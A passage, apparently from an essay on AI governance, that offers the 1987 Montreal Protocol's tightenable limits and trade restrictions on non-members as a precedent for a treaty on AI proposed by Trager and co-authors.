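The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a hopeful precedent on both points. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Its members could tighten those limits without ratifying a new treaty, and within five years they had agreed to end production almost completely by 1996. They also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, much as Trager and his co-authors propose for AI. But the United States wanted the treaty, and the largest American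 producer of the chemicals expected to sell the substitutes.
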